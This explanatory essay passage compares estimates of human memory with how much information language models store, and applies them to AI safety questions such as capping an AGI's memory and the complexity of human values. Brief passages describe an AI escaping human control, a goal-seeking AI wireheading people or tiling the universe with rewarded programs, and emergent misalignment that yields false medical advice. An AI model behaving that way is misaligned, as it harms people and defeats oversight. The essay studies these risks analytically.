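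Forecasters therefore mostly estimated computation. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as performing as many computations per second as a brain, at no greater cost. It gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed and a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. For such a forecast, the computation needed to train a model matters more than the computation needed to run it, as GPT-3 illustrates.

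Computation is also an imperfect guide. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, which now looks late, largely because she underestimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Many recent forecasts leave out the brain and extrapolate from what AI systems can do, for instance from the length of the tasks they can finish.

A few arguments still depend on the brain's storage. In *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, Liu takes the brain to have 10¹⁵ synapses, assumes that a machine needs one parameter for each, and so expects an AI with general human abilities to have 10¹⁵ parameters. Liu also cites Bartol and colleagues for about 5 bits per synapse, but only to show that an ordinary 16-bit number can represent a synapse. The synapse count alone is uncertain by a factor of five or more.

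The AI researcher Steven Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, and that 10¹⁴ operations a second would be more than enough to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A hundred billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes, so both requirements are close to what a single RTX 4090 graphics card can provide.

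Byrnes's memory figure is generous compared with what people remember in tests. It is 100 times Landauer's estimate and ten times the top of the plausible range for functional content. Several people who commented on Byrnes's post objected that stored information is the wrong quantity to use. One argued that fast circuits are never compact, so the brain could need far more wiring than its stored information would suggest. Another, a computer engineer, counted 68 trillion connections at one byte each and concluded that memory, rather than computation, would limit a machine that imitated the brain. In this estimate, a group of data-centre chips with more than enough speed would have only about 5% of the memory needed.

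Byrnes replied that the brain may need 1,000 synapses to use one stored bit in 1,000 calculations, whereas a chip can fetch the same bit repeatedly. Language models similarly reuse the same parameters for every token they produce.

Whether Byrnes's conclusion is plausible depends on the memory figure. An RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes of its memory each second, so it could go through 12.5 gigabytes 80 times a second, which is probably fast enough to keep up with a person. It has no room for 100 terabytes, and even if it did, one pass would take 100 seconds. Neither Landauer's experiments nor a count of synapses can settle which figure is right. Even the right figure wouldn't provide a date for when machines will match people, because Byrnes was estimating what it takes to run a trained AGI.

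## What follows from comparing synapses with the parameters of AI models?

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared the brain's synapses with the parameters of language models to argue that machines may learn better than people do.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton made the argument in an interview that CBS News published as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023):

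1. The largest chatbots have about a trillion connections.
2. The human brain has about 100 trillion.
3. A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than any person.
4. So it probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

Hinton had already told an interviewer that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one human (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). If a chatbot knows 300 times as much as a person and has a hundredth of the connections, each of its connections accounts for 30,000 times as much knowledge as one of the person's.

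The better method would be backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, backpropagation calculates for every connection at once whether strengthening or weakening it would have improved the answer. In a later interview, Hinton said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to make such adjustments (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). At a panel in October 2023, he suggested that digital intelligence is probably just a better form of intelligence, which couldn't evolve because it uses so much energy (transcribed by the MIT research centre CBMM, 2023).

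The "hundreds of times more" in the third step is an impression rather than a measurement, though it seems obvious to anyone who has asked a chatbot about an obscure subject. It also covers only the kind of knowledge that people write down. A person knows the way to her dentist, the sound of her brother's cough and how to put a cover on a duvet, and she uses many of her synapses for seeing and moving. If only a tenth of the brain handles language, as Mahoney assumed, the relevant number of connections falls from 100 trillion to 10 trillion, which still leaves a factor of 3,000 to explain.

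### Measuring what a model stores

The fourth step is about how much information each connection stores. Researchers can measure the most that a language model's connections can store, but they have to separate memory from skill. A model that correctly completes "seven times eight is" may have memorised the sentence, or it may have learned to multiply.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got around this by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carried log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, and a sequence carried 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data with the help of the model's predictions. The saving is what the model has stored:

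stored bits = 704 × (number of sequences) − Σ log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. If p is always 1/4, for example, each token still needs 2 bits, so the model has stored the other 9.

A model trained on few sequences stored nearly everything in them. As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total amount stored levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity. Their models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with one to eight layers and between about 80,000 and 20 million parameters. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training doesn't always find the best settings, so they treat their measurements as lower limits on capacity.

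The researchers also varied the precision of the parameters. The models held an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16 bits of storage for each parameter and 3.83 with 32 bits, so doubling the storage raised their capacity by only 9%.

In an earlier study, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much the models had learned about each person, such as a birthplace or an employer. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

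Morris and colleagues used even more repetition, training each model for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. The largest model they tabulated, with 6.9 million parameters, could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Training it on only that many would repeat each sequence more than 50,000 times. People don't study anything that often, so 3.6 bits per parameter is a limit on how much a model can store and is weak evidence of how quickly it learns.

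The models memorised individual passages of ordinary web text until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorise, they stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages, and so learns general patterns. Since a model can use one pattern to answer many questions, we can't infer from the number of bits it holds how many questions it can answer.

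### Which numbers should be compared?

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but a common estimate is 1.8 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold

1.8 × 10¹² × 3.6 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits,

or about 800 gigabytes. That is 6,500 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and between a 30th and a 220th of the brain's synaptic capacity. Neither comparison is fair, though. The first sets what a model could hold against what a person does hold. The second sets what a model can read back against what the brain's synapses could represent.

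The table matches each quantity with its counterpart.

| Quantity | GPT-4, if it has 1.8 trillion parameters | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1.8 × 10¹² | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bits their states could represent | 2.9 × 10¹³, at 16 bits each | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits the network could read back | 6.5 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Bits it has retained | not measured | about 10⁹ |

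In the third row, which is the most relevant to Hinton's argument, the brain's advantage is at most a factor of 15 and could be close to nothing. Counting connections may therefore exaggerate how much more the brain can store.

Both figures in that row are shaky. The brain's comes from idealised networks, and GPT-4's assumes that a result for models of up to 20 million parameters still applies to one 90,000 times as large. Tests at intermediate sizes give that assumption some indirect support. Morris and colleagues used their capacity figure to predict how reliably someone could tell whether a model had trained on a given text, then tested the predictions on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale from 50 (pure guessing) to 100, four of the six predictions were within about 3 points of the measured scores, and the other two were off by 4 and 9.

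### Could people simply have read less?

An earlier remark by Hinton helps to explain the difference. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes him as saying that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so "we have a lot more parameters than data". That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life. A parent who points and says "dog" gives a child perhaps 10 bits of information, and nobody labels the world for the child every second. Hinton concluded that people must do much of their learning without labels, because only the senses deliver anything like 100,000 numbers a second.

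The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a network can work well with far more parameters than its data could determine. According to the essay, engineers often train networks much larger than the task requires, because large networks are easier to train, and can then shrink some of them more than a hundredfold. The brain may have so many synapses for a similar reason. Either way, a brain with far more connections than data will have little knowledge per connection, however well it learns.

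Language models, unlike brains, are trained on far more information than they can hold. Morris and colleagues mention a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. At the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured for stories, its training text contains about 5.5 × 10¹³ bits, or 1,900 times as much. By contrast, a lifetime of learning at 2 bits a second would fill less than 1/2,500 of the brain's retrievable capacity, even on the lowest figure in the table.

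Someone who keeps 200 books in a mansion has fewer books per room than someone who keeps 5,000 in a small flat, but that doesn't make her worse at arranging shelves.

A better memory could increase the total a person learns by only a limited amount. Landauer's readers read at least 15 bits of English a second and retained 1.2. If they had retained everything, they would have learned about 12 times as much, not hundreds of times as much. To learn more than that, they would have to read more, and at their pace, reading 15 trillion tokens would take about 180,000 years of waking hours.

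A person's eyes take in far more information than any library contains, but little of it conveys facts such as the capital of Mongolia. Language models train on text that is unusually rich in facts. Developers can also run many identical copies of a model on different texts and combine what they learn. Hinton has often stressed how easily digital systems share knowledge. This advantage over people lets a model take in more text, but doesn't help it store more in each connection.

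Chatbots could therefore know more facts than people because they take in more text, even if their learning algorithms are no better. People may even learn more from each page. Mahoney estimates that a person processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. A model trained on fifteen trillion tokens processes about 60,000 times as much. If it knows only a few hundred times as many facts as a person, it has learned far fewer facts per page. This comparison understates the model's learning ability, because much of the web repeats facts the model has already learned.

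In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that people and language models are solving slightly different problems. A model has to fit a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections, which backpropagation does very well, while a brain has plenty of connections and has to learn as much as it can from each experience. Hinton gave this as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation. It is also a reason not to judge which algorithm is better by knowledge per connection.

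### How to find out

None of this refutes Hinton's suggestion, because the learning rule can make a large difference to how much a network stores. With Hopfield's rule, a network can recall about 0.14 bits per connection. Morris and colleagues cite classic work showing that a single layer of artificial neurons with the best possible settings can store up to 2 bits per parameter, about 14 times as much. If the brain is limited to a simple rule like Hopfield's, backpropagation might well store more information per connection.

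Researchers could test whether a network's storage capacity depends on its learning rule by training two artificial networks of the same size, one with backpropagation and the other with a rule that uses only the information available at each synapse. They could give both networks more random sequences than they can hold and measure how much each has stored when the total stops rising. How well the result applied to the brain would depend on how closely the second rule resembled the brain's, which nobody knows.

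A different experiment would compare how much people and models learn from the same material. Both would read an unfamiliar chapter once, and the experimenters would measure how many bits the reading saved them when they later predicted the chapter's words. At Landauer's rate, people would retain about 1,500 bits from the chapter that Kuhbandner used. If a model adjusted its parameters after one pass and retained ten times as much, that would be good evidence of a better algorithm. If it retained less, its greater knowledge would have to come from reading more.

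Researchers could also look for signs that people's memories are full. If inefficient storage limits how much people know, someone who keeps learning should lose old facts faster and faster. The pigeons that Cook and colleagues trained reached such a limit. Standing's volunteers didn't, but their pictures may have needed only 146,000 bits, far too few to fill a human brain.

At the CBMM panel, Hinton offered a different kind of evidence, arguing that brains have a much smaller advantage in learning from few examples when a student and a large language model are given the same new task. The older claim that brains need far fewer examples than neural networks came from comparing a university student with a network that knew nothing. Hinton's correction is fair, but it doesn't show how well backpropagation packs knowledge into connections, because a model that picks up a task from a few examples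 in its prompt doesn't change its parameters.

In a 2025 online exchange about the same puzzle, one writer asked how AI models remember so many more facts than people, assuming that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and the brain had 100 trillion connections, each probably more complex than a parameter. He suggested that the models might learn in a shallower way, which takes up less space but makes it harder to apply the knowledge creatively. The claim about creativity is less plausible now that AI models have helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

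A critic replied that the brain probably has far fewer than 100 trillion useful parameters, because many synapses may keep roughly random strengths. The critic argued that synapses are hard to train efficiently because each one can respond only to what happens nearby. The writer wasn't convinced, because a language model's parameters also start out random and the brain can store extra information by choosing which connections to form and remove. The critic mentioned evidence that parts of the visual system use random filters, but had no figure for how many synapses learn anything.

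That figure would be very useful, because if only one synapse in a hundred stores anything learned, the brain has about as many useful connections as GPT-4 has parameters. The critic's explanation is also partly a version of Hinton's, since the critic thinks the brain's learning method leaves most synapses untrained. But neither side needed to attribute the whole difference to how the brain stores things, because GPT-4 had also read vastly more than any person.

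### Vision models and the visual brain

Facts in text are an awkward basis for comparison because people and models read such different amounts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead compared the computing power used by AI systems with the share of the brain that does similar jobs. Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, performed about as well as people while using roughly a billion operations a second. Drexler estimated that the same job takes about a thousandth of the brain. On those figures, a whole brain would perform the equivalent of about 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate.

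*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports a similar comparison of storage by Drexler. Vision models that match or beat people on many tests typically take up about 500 megabytes, while visual processing may occupy as much as a fifth of the brain. If all the brain's synapses could hold 25 to 180 terabytes, a fifth of them could hold 5 to 36 terabytes, or 10,000 to 72,000 times the size of such a model.

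The essay lists some possible explanations. Vision models might use their parameters far more efficiently than the brain uses its synapses, the tests might require much less than 1% of what human vision can do, or a brain might be equivalent to a fairly small number of graphics cards.

The tests are narrow. Many ask a model to name the main object in a photograph, while people also use vision to judge distances, follow a ball through the air and notice that a friend looks tired. If naming objects takes a tenth of the visual system, the difference shrinks to a factor of between 1,000 and 7,000.

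Most of the remaining difference could arise because the brain needs a separate copy of each edge detector at every position, while a program can reuse one set of numbers. In the Singju Post transcript, Hinton puts the number of positions in the thousands. With 5,000 positions, the brain would use 5,000 times as many connections to hold the same information.

So vision models may store about as much as the part of the brain that does the same job, once the copies are left out. The factors of 10 and 5,000 are rough guesses, and some of the brain's later visual areas probably have less duplication. But a comparison of megabytes with synapses must allow for copying to show that the models learn more efficiently.

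### Should a safe AI have a human-sized memory?

In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) worry that an artificial general intelligence could become far more capable than people and escape human control. They propose reducing this risk by restricting its memory, speed and computing power to human levels or below.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal requires a figure for human memory, and their paper gives several. They cite Turing's range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain. They then count 10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each to get 10¹⁴ bits, but later give 10¹⁵ bits on the same assumption. For safety, they recommend a much lower figure of 10⁷ bits, which they say Turing considered a practical amount for passing his test.

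The suggested limit of 10⁷ bits seems to come from a misreading of Turing. He estimated that the imitation game would need up to 10⁹ bits, and mentioned 10⁷ as an amount of storage that engineers could practicably build in 1950. The limit is also slightly less than the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an adult has learned about English, so a machine kept within it might not have room for the language.

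The effect of a limit depends almost entirely on which human quantity it uses. The table shows the largest model each quantity would allow, assuming 16 bits per parameter.

| Basis for the limit | Bits | Parameters allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy's suggestion | 10⁷ | about 600,000 |
| Landauer's functional content | 10⁹ | about 60 million |
| Synaptic capacity | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 12 to 90 trillion |

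A limit based on functional content would be 60 million parameters, only half the size of the smallest GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. It would therefore rule out systems much less capable than people, even though functional content looks like the natural choice if the aim is a machine that holds no more knowledge than a person. A limit based on synaptic capacity would be too high, since a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would fall well below it.

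Trazzi and Yampolskiy also give an upper limit based on the size of Wikipedia rather than on the brain. They consider more than 10 gigabits unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12, and a machine that could store it would always have access to the encyclopedia. (They probably mean gigabytes, which would allow about 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each.) But a machine could be dangerous with only part of Wikipedia, such as the chemistry articles, and if it had an internet connection, it wouldn't need to store any of it.

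Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits aren't enough on their own, and assume that other restrictions would stop a machine from improving its own hardware or buying computing power online. They also point out that a well-designed machine might store information much more compactly than a brain does. This is a serious problem for any limit based on human memory, because a small memory can support great skill. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human, takes up roughly 300 megabytes. That is 2.4 × 10⁹ bits, within the plausible range for what one person remembers.

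## Do memory estimates show how complex human values are?

Some writers on AI safety argue that human values are too complicated to write down as a few rules. Memory estimates seem relevant because a person's values are presumably in her brain, and describing them shouldn't take more bits than the brain holds. Landauer's figure would put that limit at about a billion bits.

The question matters for safety because a self-improving AI might become too powerful for people to stop. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that such an AI could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. A longer description of good goals would be harder for programmers to write.

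### Yudkowsky's two theses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the complexity of value thesis in *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. The thesis concerns an AI whose programmers have to finish its goals before they switch it on, and which can't learn more by watching or questioning people. It holds that goals that led to acceptable results would have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning no short program could produce them.

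Description length matters because a long list of values might still come from a short rule, as the digits of π do. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all human value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to better compression of sensory data. Yudkowsky claims that every such attempt fails.

He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A weak machine whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. A very powerful one could find a more efficient method, such as making a vast number of brains and setting them to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to give people freedom.

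In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmer has to add something that didn't follow from the earlier explanations, such as that friends ought to be real. He thinks coding all this by hand would be at least as hard as writing rules to recognize cats in pictures, which Yudkowsky considers impossible.

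He also has a general reason to doubt that a simple principle lies behind the list. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 2⁷⁹²⁰ programs of up to 990 bytes. Fewer than one string in 10²⁴ can therefore be produced by a program at least ten bytes shorter than the string. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* quotes a passage in which he compares reducing morality to a simple formula with compressing a large computer file to 10 bits.

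The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies to strings picked at random. Most files people care about, such as books and photographs, are among the rare strings that compress. The count is a good reason to be suspicious of one-line theories of value, but it doesn't establish how long the shortest description of human values is.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. People evolved to answer questions such as which snakes are poisonous, yet they could also discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

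The fragility of value is the idea that a small mistake in describing human values could lose most or all of the value. If 1,000 bytes described worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95%, because the missing bytes could be the ones that require somebody to be conscious. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

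The 1,000 bytes are just an illustration. Neither thesis comes with an estimate of how many bits human values take.

### Can a memory estimate supply the number?

The argument for a limit assumes that values are information in the brain. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines them similarly, as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a value function estimates how much reward to expect from each situation.

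If that is right, a complete copy of what a brain holds includes the person's values, so

length of values ≤ what she has learned + what is inborn + instructions for finding the values in the rest.

People have published versions of this argument, but apparently none that uses an estimate from memory experiments. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) argues that describing a brain takes no more information than the relevant data in the fertilized egg plus the relevant data that flowed in later. The essay calls both quantities modest even by the computing standards of the 1990s. The eyes could take in more than 10¹⁸ bits in a lifetime, so the second quantity is modest only if "relevant" excludes nearly all of that.

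*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* comes closest to using a memory estimate in this way. It uses Landauer's table to discuss how much information it would take to recreate a particular person in a computer, but it doesn't apply the figure to Yudkowsky's thesis. The idea that human values have at most a billion bits of complexity is therefore an inference from separate claims, and nobody seems to have defended it in print.

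In an online discussion of how simple a superintelligence could be, one participant suggested that a friendly one need be no more complex than the total information in all human brains. Another objected that the machine would also need a rule for turning the contents of brains into a goal. Nobody has written this rule, which is the last term in the formula above, though it might be short.

Using Landauer's figure as an upper limit is also risky, because memory tests miss much of what values depend on. A man may avoid dogs because one bit him when he was three, even if he has forgotten the bite. Someone can recognize at once that a joke is cruel without being able to explain how she knows. These reactions come from emotional and perceptual learning, which Landauer didn't measure.

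A safer limit on the complexity of human values would cover everything the brain could store. The synapses alone could represent between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, at least 200,000 times Landauer's figure, and the brain may store more elsewhere. A limit that high hardly restricts how complex values could be, but a lower one might be wrong.

The limit also applies to one person at a time. An AI that served everyone could use one description of the values people share, but it would need to know how their other values differ. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh one person's values against another's.

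If "values" means what a person would want after long reflection, her brain may hold only the starting point for that reflection. The arguments and experiences that would change her mind would be additional information.

### What would a billion bits rule out?

Even if the limit of a billion bits were correct, it wouldn't refute the complexity of value. Yudkowsky claims that Frankena's list won't fit into a page of Python code, which is about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. A description of human values could be sixty thousand times that long and still be within the limit.

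An estimate of human memory capacity doesn't show that human values are complex, because it sets only an upper limit on how much information those values contain. A machine could store the contents of every library and still have a goal that can be described in one line, such as making paperclips. Human values might likewise take up a tiny part of what people remember, most of which consists of things like song lyrics and directions.

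One participant in an online debate argued that human values are complex because the brain is so large. He reasoned that the brain holds a lot of data, and that expecting all of it to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner on a regular grid. Someone replied that much of the data may have nothing to do with values. For example, a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, and a description of what she cares about can leave that out. The reply seems right. Complex values would be unsurprising in a complex brain, but someone still has to show which of the brain's contents a description of those values must include.

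A billion bits is also little enough for a machine to learn. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it would fit into a model with about 280 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Something can be far too complicated to write by hand and still be easy to learn from examples. Nobody has written a good set of rules for recognizing cats, yet vision models of a few hundred megabytes recognize them easily.

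Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with this. He claims only that there is no simple goal that programmers could write directly, and the thesis as described on Arbital exempts indirect methods, such as an AI that learns values from people or asks when it is unsure. He worries that the examples an AI learns from may not settle every detail. If they left 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, 2⁴⁰⁰ different sets of values would fit the examples equally well, and some could be terrible.

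Whether the examples are good enough depends on what kind they are. A person who answered a yes-or-no question every five seconds would need more than three lifetimes of waking hours to provide a billion bits. Ordinary writing provides much more information. The text Meta used to train its eight-billion-parameter model contained roughly 55,000 billion bits, though most of it has little to do with what people value.

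### Limits from the genome

Tim Tyler, a frequent participant in these debates, based a rival limit on DNA. He proposed that biologists can approximate most creatures' values by treating them as resource-limited maximizers of their own genes. He put the compressed human genome at about 70 megabytes, or 5.6 × 10⁸ bits, and offered this figure as a first estimate of the complexity of human values. He added that people also act partly for the benefit of their pets, foods, parasites and ideas, which would raise the total.

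Compressing a whole genome to 70 megabytes is hard without a reference copy, since specialized programs usually cut its 750 megabytes by only about a fifth. The figure may better fit a list of the genome's differences from such a copy. The description of people's values is even less convincing. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would try to donate as much sperm as he could, and hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people drives that once tended to spread their genes, such as a liking for sex and sugar, and people follow these drives even when contraception or sweeteners defeat the original purpose.

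Commenters on *Value is Fragile* had a similar argument about Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its method for judging positions had about 8,000 parts. One commenter thought that anyone who knew the aim was to win at chess could throw away all the parts and rebuild them, and that human values were the same sort of implementation detail. Another replied that if Deep Blue had taken joy in carrying out the 8,000 parts, whether or not it won, those parts would have been its values, and losing them would have been a disaster for it. By the same reasoning, although evolution's purpose may have a short description, human values consist of the many parts that people care about.

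The genome can still limit the complexity of the inborn part of human values without Tyler's assumption. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* proposes an upper limit of about 10 gigabytes, which would cover the genomes of humans and enough crops to feed them, along with some chemistry and facts about the Earth. A computer could use this data to simulate whole human societies and study what they wanted, though by the essay's own account this would take an absurd amount of computation.

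With unlimited computation, the description could be shorter still. Yudkowsky mentions a program that might need only 100 internal states and would re-run evolution until it produced a species like ours. He excludes it, partly because nobody could run it and partly because it would create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. A limit is useful only if a machine could unpack the description in a reasonable time. Limits based on memory are more useful, because brains turn what they store into judgments within seconds.

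### A few thousand lines of code

Steven Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, from a series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. In his account, the learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and initially produces random output. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules and rewards. It might reward a squirrel for burying nuts or a person for gaining status.

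Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that fairly complete pseudocode for the hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines. (Pseudocode is an outline of a program in a mixture of code and ordinary language.) One invented example is a rule that an animal close to starvation should feel hungry, tolerate more pain, lose interest in sex and get a bigger reward for eating. Three thousand lines of 40 characters come to about a million bits, a thousandth of Landauer's figure. A real program would probably be longer, because it would have to spell out the steps behind phrases such as "close to starvation".

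This is an estimate of the inborn drives, though, which aren't the same as values. Concepts like debt and soy sauce exist only in the learning part, not in the steering part. An explicit goal such as getting out of debt comes from both drives and learned knowledge.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), published by CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner of how this could work. In this theory, a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends in certain situations. The theory treats values as a collection of such tendencies.

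A short list of drives doesn't limit how complex the resulting values can be. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes the same point about AI, arguing that a simple reward can produce complicated values if the training data are complicated. Two sisters may be born with the same liking for company and sweet food, but one comes to care about keeping her grandmother's bakery open and the other about a choir in a different country. The information that distinguishes their values came from their experiences.

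A longer life history doesn't necessarily produce more complicated values either, since people forget most of what happens to them, and much of what they remember doesn't change what they care about. The commenter thinks human values aren't especially simple but don't fill all the brain's spare capacity. This is plausible, but it leaves a very wide range of possible complexity.

### Books and language models

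*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* also estimates the practical length directly, by asking how much an AI would have to read to look after people. The low figure is based on what zookeepers know. Ten 1,000-page books on keeping animals and ten on veterinary medicine might be enough for one species, which comes to about 100 megabytes. The essay guesses a similar amount for raising children. The high figure assumes a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to ecology, which would take up to a terabyte with pictures. The estimates range from 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, and even the largest would fit on a USB stick.

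The low end, 8 × 10⁸ bits, is close to Landauer's figure, but the two are hardly comparable. The essay counts uncompressed pages, and compression would shrink plain English to about an eighth of its size. Most of the pages would also contain facts rather than values. A doctor needs a textbook to know which drugs damage the liver, but hardly any information to know that patients want healthy livers. At the high end, ten million pages would take about 80 years to read at the pace of Landauer's volunteers, so no individual's values could depend on knowing them all.

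Language models provide an upper limit that is easier to check. In the discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one participant pointed out that models with 8 billion parameters have a decent approximation of what people mean by "good". Such a model takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the approximation must take up less than that because the model also stores a great deal besides ethics. The participant wanted to know what fraction of the parameters deal with goodness, which nobody has measured.

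The limit is only as accurate as the approximation. A model's judgments might match those of thoughtful people on lying and theft but still be wrong about situations nobody has written about, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky.

| Starting point | Bits | What it limits or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's pseudocode | about 10⁶ | Inborn drives |
| Tyler's compressed genome | 5.6 × 10⁸ | Inborn information |
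| Landauer's functional content | 10⁹ | What memory tests detect in one person |
| Books on looking after people | 8 × 10⁸ to 8 × 10¹² | Mostly facts about people |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | An approximation of goodness, plus everything else the model knows |
| Synaptic capacity | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Everything one person's synapses could hold |

For a developer who already has a language model, the relevant quantity is how much more information the model needs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. Access to a trained model cannot lengthen that program, and can shorten it by at most the size of the model.

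The instruction "behave as a kind and sensible person would" takes about 50 bytes. If a model understood it perfectly, those 50 bytes would be enough to specify human values to it, though specifying them from scratch could still take billions of bits. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns the length from scratch, but a developer with a good model may have to supply only the shorter description.

### Do values pass through a narrow bottleneck?

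*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain. Small genetic changes could then adjust behaviour without disrupting everything else. If people's values vary along about 10 dimensions instead of 1,000, a machine should need far fewer examples to learn them. The essay also treats the inconsistency of human values as encouraging, because compression that loses information would produce it.

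The calculation uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for a machine that learns by watching an expert. The machine has a list of k features that the expert might care about, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars, and it assumes that the expert's goal is a weighted sum of them. The number of demonstrations is

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is how far the machine may fall short of the expert, which the essay sets at 0.1, and δ is the accepted chance of failure, set at 0.05. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the expert looks. The results are:

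| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion examples, but that a reduction by a factor of about 200 might make the problem solvable. It expresses confidence in the direction of the effect but not in the numbers.

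Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are enough, so the numbers don't support the conclusion. A better method might need far fewer. If the formula did give a minimum, even ten dimensions would require 120 million demonstrations, or one every three seconds of a child's waking life until age 18. Children evidently learn what people around them care about from much less.

The number of dimensions also doesn't tell us how many bits it takes to describe human values. Ten weights at 16 bits each take 160 bits, but a machine also needs definitions of the features the weights apply to. If one feature is "how much this hurts someone's dignity", most of the complexity is in defining that feature, and the 160 bits don't include the definition.

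Some of the essay's evidence comes from research on the insides of language models. A model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, and researchers look for patterns of change in those numbers, called directions, that affect the model's behaviour. In one study the essay cites, four directions reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on people's preferences. A commenter also cites work on emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to write bad code also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions often control this change.

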